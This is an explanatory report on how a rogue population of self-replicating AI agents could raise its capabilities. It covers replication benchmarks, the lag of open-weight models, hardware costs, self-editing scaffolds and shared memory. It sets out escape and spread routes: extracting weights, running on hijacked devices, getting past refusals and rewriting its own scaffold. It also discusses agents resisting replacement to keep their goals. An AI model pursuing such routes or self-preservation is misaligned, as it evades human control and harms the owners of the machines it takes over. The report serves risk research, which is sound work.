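# How a rogue AI population could raise its own capabilities toward the frontier

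## What is a rogue AI population, and what fixes its level of capability?

A rogue AI population is a set of AI agents that keep running and copying themselves with no person or organisation in control of them. An agent is a language model joined to software that lets it run commands, browse the web, send messages and carry on with a task over many steps. To last, the agents would have to rent computers or take over other people's. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation" for an AI model that deploys and spreads itself without human control, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices*.

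Nobody had publicly identified a rogue AI population by late November 2026, but laboratory tests suggest that several of the skills it would need are within reach of current models. How much harm it could do and how long it could survive would depend largely on how capable its agents were and whether they could become more capable once they were on their own.

Two arrangements fit the definition. In a weight-holding population, the agents have their own copy of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. They run the model on machines they control and can alter it. In a hosted population, an agent consists only of prompts (written instructions), files of stored memory and some account details. The model runs on the servers of a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and the agent pays to send it requests over the internet.

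A hosted agent is easy to copy because a few text files are enough, and it improves as soon as the company upgrades the model behind the service. But if the company closes the account, the agent has nothing capable left to run on. A weight-holding agent can't be cut off this way, but it has to move tens or hundreds of gigabytes to every new machine and find hardware strong enough to run the model, which stays as good as it was on the day the agent acquired it. An agent could also use a hosted model for hard work and keep the weights of a weaker one in reserve. After a cut-off, its capability would then depend on the reserve model.

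Anthony Aguirre, who heads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, described in Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) how an agent could become independent of its developer. The agent would find a way to run on a cloud provider's hardware instead of its developer's, and would either pay for the service or run there without the paying customer's knowledge. The developer could then no longer shut it down.

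### Weights, training and the capability ceiling

A language model takes in text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It computes the prediction by combining the text with its weights, also called parameters. Small models have a few billion weights, and large ones have hundreds of billions or more.

Developers set a model's weights in stages. The first and usually the largest is pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token across trillions of words of text. After each batch, an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but follows instructions poorly. Post-training makes it useful. One part of post-training is fine-tuning, which continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as examples of good answers. Another is reinforcement learning,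 in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Training one model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation. Some developers then publish the weights for anyone to download, and a model released this way is called an open-weight model.

Inference is running a trained model to produce output. The scaffold (some researchers say "harness") is the software around the model, including its prompts, tools, memory and the loop that lets the model act.

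Training and inference differ enormously in cost. The usual measure is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. As a rule of thumb, a model that uses all its weights for every token needs about 2 FLOP per weight to write a token, and about 6 FLOP per weight to train on one. For a model of 30 billion parameters pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives:

- writing one token: 2 × 30 billion = 60 billion FLOP
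- pretraining: 6 × 30 billion × 15 trillion = 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The pretraining run takes as much computation as generating 45 trillion tokens. An H100, the Nvidia data-centre chip used here as the unit of computing power, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its theoretical peak. One H100 can run the model comfortably but would need about 85 years at full speed to pretrain it. Laboratories therefore use thousands of chips in one place, with very fast links between them. Decentralized training, which spreads one training run over separate machines connected only by the ordinary internet, has far slower links. Agents that can easily run a model may therefore be far from able to pretrain one.

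Inference does not change a model's weights, so an agent that works for a year ends with the same model it started with, whatever it has written in its notes. In his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes the founders of the start-up Noeri: "Most AI today is trained once and then frozen". Noeri is selling a remedy for this, but the description is fair. Agents with frozen weights can still improve for a while by keeping better records, writing themselves tools, dividing up the work or spending more tokens on each problem, all of which make fuller use of what the weights already allow. Their capability ceiling is the most they can do with the model they run on. To get past it, they must train that model further or replace it.

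### Tests of self-replication

*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), was an early systematic attempt to measure whether AI agents could sustain themselves. It divides the problem into four domains: obtaining resources, extracting a model's weights, setting up copies on new computers, and staying there for long periods. The team wrote 86 tasks in 20 families and tested frontier models on them. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 of the 20 on the hardest variants alone. The models could rent cloud machines and extract weights protected by simple security, but they did badly at passing the identity checks that banks and some cloud providers require, and at setting up deployments that would last.

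Black and colleagues concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time, though they were improving fast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now several generations old, so its scores are best read as a lower bound on what current models can do. Testing newer models would not remove one limit of the design. AISI cautioned that success on every component task would not guarantee success at the whole sequence, where one failed step ends the attempt.

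Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested all the steps of the sequence together. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) instructed agents to break into a second machine on a closed network and set up a working copy of a model there. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests.

| Model driving the agent | Weights the agent copied | Successful runs, leaving out refusals |
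|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | its own | 9 of 47 (19%) |
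| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | its own | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The success rate of Claude models rose from 6% to 81% in under a year of releases. Air and colleagues give several caveats. Each target had a single planted weakness of low difficulty and no defences behind it. The agents were told to do this, so the results show what models can do but not whether any would try it unprompted. The percentages also omit runs in which the model refused. This is reasonable for measuring ability, but it affects some results. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, and its success rate falls from 33% to 15% if refusals count as failures.

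The middle column of the table matters most for a population's level of capability. The weights of Claude and GPT models are closed, so the agents copied the open-weight Qwen instead. When an Opus 4.6 agent succeeds, it leaves behind a Qwen agent, which then succeeds at the next break-in 19% of the time. The descendants' capability is limited by the weights the founding agent could copy, however strong that agent was.

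Copies went on to make further copies. In a chain of Qwen3.5-122B agents, the success rate was 9% at the second machine and 6% at the third. In a separate demonstration, the smaller Qwen3.6-27B passed through three target machines, in the United States, Finland and India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help after the first instruction. A population grows only if each copy makes more than one further copy, on average, before somebody removes it. On similarly easy targets, that takes about 17 attempts at a 6% success rate and two at 81%.

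Critics have focused on how easy the targets were. In remarks to The Guardian reported by Futurism, Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much worse results in a company network with even moderate monitoring. He added that sending 100 gigabytes across a network for every new host would be very conspicuous. These objections do not contradict the trend between model generations, but they suggest that the absolute percentages are a poor guide to performance against defended systems. Outside experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using such agents than about agents acting alone.

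On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team published a study of small open-weight models (under 30 billion parameters) and cheap household devices with an internet connection. For one experiment, the team bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes. None had more than 4 gigabytes of memory, so the team split one 26-billion-parameter Google model across all of them, as Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* describes. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day.

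A separate replication test used eight emulated devices that were already open to access. The team left out the break-in step because it judged that earlier work had covered it, and tested whether a model could set up inference on an unfamiliar device and continue from there. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, completed the chain on all eight devices in four out of five runs, according to the Russian trade report *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026). It was the only open-weight model in the test to do so, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*.

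The small models completed only some steps of the chain. Qwen3.5-9B, with 9 billion parameters, got inference running on eight of nine classes of hardware but could not complete the full chain. When each generation of this model left notes for the next, its success rate at the set-up step rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%. The notes improved its performance without changing its weights, so the ceiling on its capability stayed the same.

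Such a population would be slow and weak. Centrum.cz gives 28 to 51 hours for the smaller model to get inference running, and 71 to 150 hours for the larger. Anthropic also estimated that a fleet the size of Kimwolf, a botnet of some two million hijacked devices, could support about 133,000 copies, or one for every 15 devices, with a combined computing power of at most 40 H100s. The population's advantage would be that it has no central point at which to switch it off.

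The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reported Anthropic's projection that small models could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026, with replicators that carry their own small weights following soon after. The projection is a rough extrapolation from the rate at which small models have been improving, and the tests behind it left out the hardest security steps. Ravid Shwartz Ziv, a researcher at Anthropic's competitor Meta, made that criticism in a post that the partisan site Townhall reprinted in *Anthropic Says AI Models May Soon Replicate Across Household Devices* (2026). He wrote that the network was simulated, its ports were deliberately unauthenticated, and the capable model ran on separate servers.

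He is right on the facts, and the last is the most damaging, because somebody can stop a replicator that depends on a server elsewhere by cutting off its access to that server. The open access is more realistic than it sounds, since some devices of this type ship with almost no protection. Still, nobody has shown a small model carrying out the whole process on real devices: getting in, installing itself, and repeating the process from there.

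### Whether any such population exists

The agents that broke into outside systems during 2026 belonged to the laboratories that were running them at the time. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites*, reported traces of OpenAI agents on at least a dozen more websites. In late November, Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* reviewed the year's loss-of-control events, including one that OpenAI had disclosed on 18 November, and the agents at the centre of its account also belonged to a developer. Oliver Sourbut, a co-author of RepliBench, writes in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026) that AI systems have already broken into other people's computers and out of their own test environments, while full escape remains hypothetical "but perhaps nearby".

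Laboratory prototypes have come closer than anything seen outside the lab. Clark's *Import AI 467* describes one, built by a group led from the University of Toronto, that ran its model on the machines it had captured. Mint's *From smart TVs to ovens* states explicitly that Anthropic's experiments do not establish autonomous replication in the real world today.

The lack of a known case is at best moderate evidence that no rogue population exists. A large population on hijacked machines would probably attract attention, as Kimwolf did, but a few agents that pay for their hosting might look like any other customers.

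### Raising one's own level and closing the gap

The frontier is the capability of the strongest models that any developer has at a given date. Because the frontier moves, a population can become more capable and still fall further behind. It narrows the gap only while it improves faster than the leading laboratories do. Suppose a population starts 10 points below the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates for each model from many benchmarks. If the population gains 10 points in a year and the frontier gains 15, the population reaches the frontier's starting level, but the gap grows to 15 points.

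Those laboratories add chips and also find methods that get more from each chip. Effective compute measures both by multiplying computing power by the efficiency of the training methods, so twice the chips, with methods that need half the FLOP for the same result, give four times the effective compute. Laboratories also use their best models to help develop the next ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. The figure is Anthropic's own, and code is only part of research, but a rogue population would be trying to catch up with developers who also have AI help and have far more hardware.

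In Palisade's test, Qwen3.6-27B, which anyone can download and run on a single data-centre chip, succeeded in 33% of runs. No closed model from 2025 exceeded 16% in the same test. Anyone running the best small open model had therefore gained an ability that frontier models had barely possessed a few months earlier. By then, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of runs.

Some tasks depend on a population's absolute level of capability, and others on its level relative to the frontier. Setting up a model on an unprotected TV box will be about as hard next year as it is this year, so the population's absolute level determines whether it can do it. Getting past a cloud provider's identity checks or a company's intrusion monitoring means competing with defenders who can buy frontier models, so a population that improves more slowly than the frontier may lose the ability to do it. One well-known argument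 holds that scarce computing power would make a population fall behind in this way.

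## How far would new open-weight releases carry it?

The argument from scarce computing power applies mainly to training, and a rogue population can get a better model without training one. Several companies pay to train models and then publish the weights. Whenever one of them releases a stronger model, the agents can download it and continue their work with it, which raises their capability ceiling to that of the new model.

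Switching to a new model would be fairly simple. An agent's memory is a set of text files, and its scaffold sends text to a model and acts on the reply, so neither depends much on which model is used. The agents would download the new weights, start the model on a machine with enough memory and direct the scaffold's requests to it. They would have to adjust some prompts and tools, because models expect different formats. A download of 525 gigabytes, the size of one recent release in compressed form, takes about 70 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second. Licences would not delay the agents, because licence terms only bind people a court can reach.

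If the population relied on new open-weight releases, its maximum capability would rise in steps as better models came out. If it could run the best open models, it would trail the frontier by the gap between them and the best closed models.

### The lag of open models

Epoch AI found that between January 2023 and October 2025 the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of three months, or around 7 ECI points. For 1 January to 28 May 2026, it put the lag at four months and the gap at 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11). The Chinese developer Moonshot AI published Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6 on the ECI. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later, scored 159.4.

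To measure the lag in months, Epoch identified the open model with the highest score so far on each day in the period. It then found the most recent date on which the frontier model of the time was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted the open model as level with an older frontier model if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. This test is generous to open models, and when Epoch required the open model's main score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

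The generous test probably explains why the lag in months does not match the gap in points. The frontier has lately been rising by about 15 ECI points a year, so a four-month lag should equal about 5 points, but Epoch measured 8. A six-month lag would equal 7.5. The stricter figure is the better guide to a rogue population's position, because it measures how long ago the frontier was at the level of today's best open model.

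Even six months may understate the lag. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public tests, and that closed laboratories do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared the two kinds of benchmark and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside companies to host the open models, and a poor hosting set-up can lower the scores.

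Kimi K3.1 Pro leads the recent open releases on several rankings, but how close it comes to the frontier depends on the test. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reproduces Moonshot's results. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, the model scored 65.7%, against 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Agent Arena, which ranks models using real users' sessions, placed it first among open models but 13th overall.

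Government testers have reached figures similar to Epoch's. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that this Chinese open-weight model, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

A population that needs to break into computers, or keep others out of its own, would depend heavily on its cyber skills. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in these skills, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, on which the open-weight GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. The upper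 figure comes from attacks on simulated networks. The main attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert about 20 hours, by AISI's estimate. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them, and they contained no active defenders.

The narrowing may not have lasted. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that British and American government testers found Moonshot's Kimi K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading US models. By October, the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index was GLM-5.3, which matched the closed frontier of six to seven months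 earlier, according to Epoch's *Open-weight models*.

### What a population could afford to run

Anyone can download the best open models, but few machines can run them. Mistral AI, a French developer, published the weights of Mistral Large 4 on 29 October 2026. The model has about 1,050 billion parameters, according to menow.fr's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Large 4*. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, but users can compress weights to 4 bits, usually with a small loss of quality. At 4 bits, or half a byte, the sum is:

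- memory for the weights: 1.05 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 525 GB
- chips with 80 GB of memory each: 525 ÷ 80 = 6.6, so at least seven

The model also needs memory for the text it is working on. News.at's *Mistral Large 4* notes that all the examples in Mistral's documentation use eight chips. The same arithmetic gives very different results for other open models, including the two Qwen models from Palisade's replication test and GLM-5.2, whose size is reported in *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*.

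| Open-weight model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | 80 GB chips for the weights alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 525 GB | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 377 GB | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 122 billion | 61 GB | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 1, or a good gaming card |

The three largest models use a design called mixture of experts, which saves computation but not memory. Mistral Large 4 contains 128 specialised sub-networks, and only four of them, plus one shared by all tokens, run at each step. About 52 billion parameters are therefore active for each token, but the next token may need different ones, so the whole model has to be available. Agents without enough chips could leave most of it on a disk, but this would be slow. At 4 bits per parameter, the active weights take up 26 GB, and a drive that reads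 5 GB a second would need about five seconds to load them for each token.

A population with some income could afford to rent the chips. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, a server with eight H100s costs $384 a day and can answer requests from many agents at once. Agents could also buy tokens from companies that host open models. At the developers' list prices, AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Using hosted open models is also safer for the agents than depending on a closed model, because if one host closes their account, another may offer the same weights.

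A population with weaker hardware would be further behind. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. Over roughly the same period, the best open-weight models were only three months behind. At the recent pace, the frontier advances about 15 ECI points in a full year, so agents confined to a gaming computer could be roughly twice as far from it as the best open model is. Epoch's finding is more than a year old and the lag may have changed, but these agents could not have a better open model than populations with better hardware, which can also run every small one.

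Household devices, such as the TV boxes in Anthropic's experiment, are weaker still. A population running on such devices would have to wait for a better small model, because a new flagship release would not raise its maximum capability.

### Leaked weights

Model weights that developers meant to restrict have occasionally leaked to the public. In February 2023 Meta began sharing its LLaMA models with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 a compressed copy of a Mistral model appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Both leaks began with copies that the developer had shared outside the company.

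Neither model was at the frontier. If a frontier model leaked in the same way, a population that could afford the hardware to run it would match that model almost immediately, then begin to fall behind again when the developer released its next one. Agents could prepare for such a leak but could not count on one. Deliberate theft would face much stronger defences.

### Whether the agents would want to switch

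Agents that could upgrade to a new model might choose not to. Any goals a model acquired in training are in its weights, so they would not pass to the new model along with the memory files and prompts. According to a long-standing argument in AI safety, an agent that wants some outcome has a reason to resist being replaced by one that does not, because the replacement makes that outcome less likely. If so, agents with firm goals of their own would hesitate to hand their accounts and machines to a model that another company trained.

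The argument is weaker for agents whose aims come mostly from their instructions, because those instructions would pass to the new model unchanged. In Palisade's test, Claude and GPT agents set up copies of a different model because Palisade had told them to, so the test doesn't settle whether an agent with goals of its own would agree to be replaced.

Cautious agents could first test the new model by giving it their records and watching what it chose to do. They could also keep the old model in charge and use the new one only for difficult work. Both precautions require a weaker model to judge a stronger one, and the weaker model might miss signs that the stronger one was pursuing other goals.

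A population also has no central authority that could forbid the change. Suppose a tenth of the agents switch, and their greater ability lets them double in number each month while the rest grow by half. The agents that switched would be the majority within eight months, even if no others switched. This selection effect seems a stronger reason to expect upgrades than any guess about what a typical agent would want, though it fails if the better model is so expensive to run that it slows copying.

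Whether the "same" population has then improved depends on why one asks. The founding agents may well not get what they wanted, because the population's goals have changed. For the people trying to shut it down, that change matters less than the fact that more capable agents now hold the same machines and accounts, still with nobody in control.

The new model could also refuse to go on, as GPT-5.4 often did in Palisade's test. Mistral reports that Large 4 declines 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, according to news.at. But such refusals are a weak barrier in open models. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but a few repeat attempts were enough to get past the refusals. Anyone with the weights can also train the refusals away.

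### What could stop the rise

New open-weight releases can keep raising the population's capabilities only while developers keep publishing strong models, and developers' decisions in 2026 have been mixed. Meta had published the weights of its Llama models but released Muse Spark in April without them. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* recounts that Alibaba also kept its best model closed that spring, while DeepSeek published V4. In August, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the Chinese developer Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls before publishing the weights.

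Two companies released large open-weight models in the autumn, Mistral in October and Moonshot in early November. Moonshot put its flagship on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). On 16 November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters, according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026). Alibaba promised to make smaller versions of the series available soon, The Straits Times reported in *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*.

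Some developers now reduce a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks before publishing its weights. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that Tencent and Moonshot both did this. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model's score on an internal test of cybersecurity skills fell from 90.5% to 81%, so by Moonshot's own measure it kept most of its ability.

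Government action could have a larger effect, above all in China. Transpacifica notes that Chinese laboratories supply practically all of the up-to-date open language models. On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed that companies should need a licence to export the core technology of their most advanced models, including the weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would fall under the rule if it met any one of three conditions:

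- its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it counts as globally leading, which the draft defines as a place in the world's top ten on any of several measures

By ChinaTalk's count, no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October, and only four had reached the second since mid-2024. The third threshold could cover many more, since different rankings put different models in the top ten. Weights that are already public would be exempt, so companies have a reason to publish quickly.

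The public consultation ran until 15 November (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). In the meantime, exporters had to register transfers of the listed technologies in advance. Moonshot published its 2.8-trillion-parameter model almost three weeks after this requirement began, so the requirement has not worked as a ban. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as a sign that Beijing can stop open-weight releases if it chooses, not that it intends to now. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* argues that open models spread Chinese technology and influence abroad, which gives Beijing a reason to let the releases continue.

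The debate in Washington has been about banning or restricting Chinese models. A ban on their use by American companies would do little to hinder a rogue population, which could download the weights wherever they remained online. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models has reportedly left out open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

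If every developer stopped publishing weights tomorrow, the agents would keep the models they had, because nobody can recall weights that others have already copied. But unless they found another way to improve, they would fall behind as fast as the frontier advanced, and a gap of 8 ECI points would grow to 23 after a year. If developers withheld only their largest models, the effect would depend on the agents' hardware. Agents with a rented server would lose their next upgrade. Those on cheap hardware, which could never have run Qwen4-Max, would be little affected as long as developers kept releasing smaller versions.

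### The same weights for everyone else

Defenders can download each new model on the same day as the agents. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

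Some evidence supports the critic. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, for roughly $1,000 each. In that case both sides had the same model, and the attacker needed less time.

Defenders keep an advantage even after a new open release, because they can buy access to closed models months before open ones catch up. This is why AISI describes the lag as preparation time. A bank or a cloud provider can use those months to find and fix its weaknesses, but few owners of old TV boxes will.

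## How much could it gain without changing its weights?

Between model releases, the cheapest way for the agents to improve is to get more out of the model they have. They can rewrite the scaffold, store and share lessons and tools, and use more inference compute on each task. Agents with a poor scaffold may be performing well below what their model can do.

Some of these gains last longer than others. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, points out that revising an answer helps only with the task at hand, whereas changes to the scaffold and to stored skills accumulate.

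### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

A scaffold is ordinary code, so an agent that can program can edit it. The hard part is knowing which edits help. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are out of reach in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Their system begins with an archive containing one simple coding agent and repeats five steps:

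1. It picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores are more likely to be parents, and agents that already have many working children are less likely.
2. A language model reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent treats the proposal as a programming task and makes the change in a copy of its own code. The result is a child agent.
4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks. Stronger children go on to more, up to 200.
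5. The child joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate on SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on fixing real bugs in software projects, had risen from 20% to 50%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The useful edits were ordinary. The original agent could only view or overwrite whole files, while its descendants could view selected lines and replace a single passage. Later agents tried several solutions and had a model choose the best.

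Zhang and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. When they kept only the latest working agent instead of an archive, the SWE-bench score reached just 23%. When the original agent made every edit, so that the editor never improved, the score reached 39%. By the second comparison, 19 of the 30 points came from ordinary trial and error, and 11 from agents getting better at improving agents.

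Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's own score is a weak guide to how good its descendants will become. Their successor to the Darwin system therefore chooses parents by pooling the test results of each agent and all its descendants. If together they have passed 60 tests out of 100, the agent rates 0.6 as a parent, whatever its own score. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, this method improved from 40% to 56.7%. The Darwin system reached 53.3% with the same models, which is only two tasks fewer, but the new search took less than half the processor time. The Polyglot run is more relevant to a rogue population because it used only open-weight Qwen models, and it improved from 20.3% to 30.5%.

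Both systems keep part of their improvement process fixed. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets agents also rewrite the part that decides what to improve, and tests them on other work besides coding. Polyglot scores rose from 8.4% to 26.7%. On predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, the score rose from 0 to 71%. The starting agent scored 0 because it failed to give its answers in the required format, so a fairer baseline is the 63% scored by a reviewing program that people designed.

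The same team then gave the evolved improvers an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. In 50 rounds they produced graders that scored 63%, while the original improver produced nothing that worked. The team also ran systems that could rewrite themselves for 200 rounds. One starting from scratch reached 61%, and one starting from the evolved agents reached 64%. That difference is not statistically significant, so although experience made the search faster, it did not clearly raise the final score.

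The Chinese developer MiniMax made a similar claim in 2026 about its commercial model M2.7. It said the model had worked through about 100 rounds of improvement without human help and gained 30% in performance. If this self-reported figure is a relative gain, it would raise an agent's score from, say, 40% to 52%.

### What the gains amount to

The size of a reported gain depends heavily on the starting point.

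| System and test | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents, Polyglot | 8.4% | 26.7% | 18.3 |
| Darwin, SWE-bench Verified (subset) | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
| Huxley, SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | 40.0% | 56.7% | 16.7 |
| Huxley, SWE-bench Verified (all 500 tasks) | 53.2% | 61.4% | 8.2 |
| Hyperagents, olympiad grading, starting from a grader designed by people | 56.1% | 60.1% | 4.0 |

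The rows are only roughly comparable because the tests and models differ. But the large gains all came from deliberately bare starting agents, and a rogue population would have no reason to start with one because it could download a good scaffold for free. The best Darwin agent only about matched the best open scaffold that people had built for SWE-bench. The last two rows are therefore the better guide to what self-editing might add, and the 8.2-point gain took 8,000 test evaluations.

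A better model can add more than a better scaffold. Wang and colleagues tested their best agent on SWE-bench Lite tasks that were not used in the search. With GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, the evolved scaffold raised the score from 34.8% to 40.1%. Switching to the full GPT-5 in the same scaffold raised it to 48.8%.

A population that upgraded its model might also lose some of the benefit of its earlier work on scaffolds. The scaffold that the Darwin system evolved on SWE-bench carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, raising its score from 19% to 59.5%. The one it evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini added only about one point to the scores of each of two Claude models. Zhang and colleagues read both results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but a one-point gain is weak support.

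There is also a theoretical limit. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) argues that if access to the model and to feedback stays fixed, one unchanging program could in principle reproduce everything such an evolving archive does. This limit is loose because it concerns what is computable at all, and the paper doesn't estimate how much agents could gain in practice.

### Lessons and tools shared between copies

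The Darwin system's SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, enough to rent the eight-chip server from the previous section for 57 days. That is a lot of money for one agent, but a population of 1,000 could split it at $22 each, because any copy can use the finished scaffold.

Lessons are just as easy to copy. Agents in the *Hyperagents* experiments began keeping a written memory without being told to. In one entry, an agent noted that generation 55 was the most accurate at reviewing papers but too harsh, that generation 64 was better balanced, and that the next version should combine the two. In a later entry, an agent recorded that a change had over-corrected and cut accuracy from 61% to 52%, and it then revised its instructions. The notes that Anthropic's small replicating models left for their successors worked the same way, though on a simpler task.

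An agent can also save tools. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which writes and changes its own tools while working on a software problem. If the agent saves a tool that worked, with a note on when to use it, every other copy can use it without having to invent it again.

A large population could divide up the search for improvements and share each discovery as a small text file, which needs no fast connection. The Darwin archive is a modest example, since each agent builds on code that its ancestors wrote. There is less evidence on many independent copies pooling their memories, and there are reasons to expect the gain to grow more slowly than the number of copies. Copies with the same weights tend to miss the same things. False lessons spread as easily as true ones, and an outsider who gained control of one copy could plant false lessons. Each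 agent must also find the few notes that matter for its task, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once.

### More inference on each task

An agent can use more inference on a task by reasoning for longer, revising its answer or starting over several times. Revision works best when the model gets outside feedback on what went wrong, such as an error message from a program. Chen and colleagues review research in which models without such feedback largely failed to correct their own reasoning and sometimes changed right answers to wrong ones.

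The value of repeated attempts is easy to calculate in the ideal case. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, the attempts are independent, and a perfect checker recognises a correct answer. The chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a task with p = 5%:

- 1 attempt: 5%
- 10 attempts: 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%
- 50 attempts: 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%

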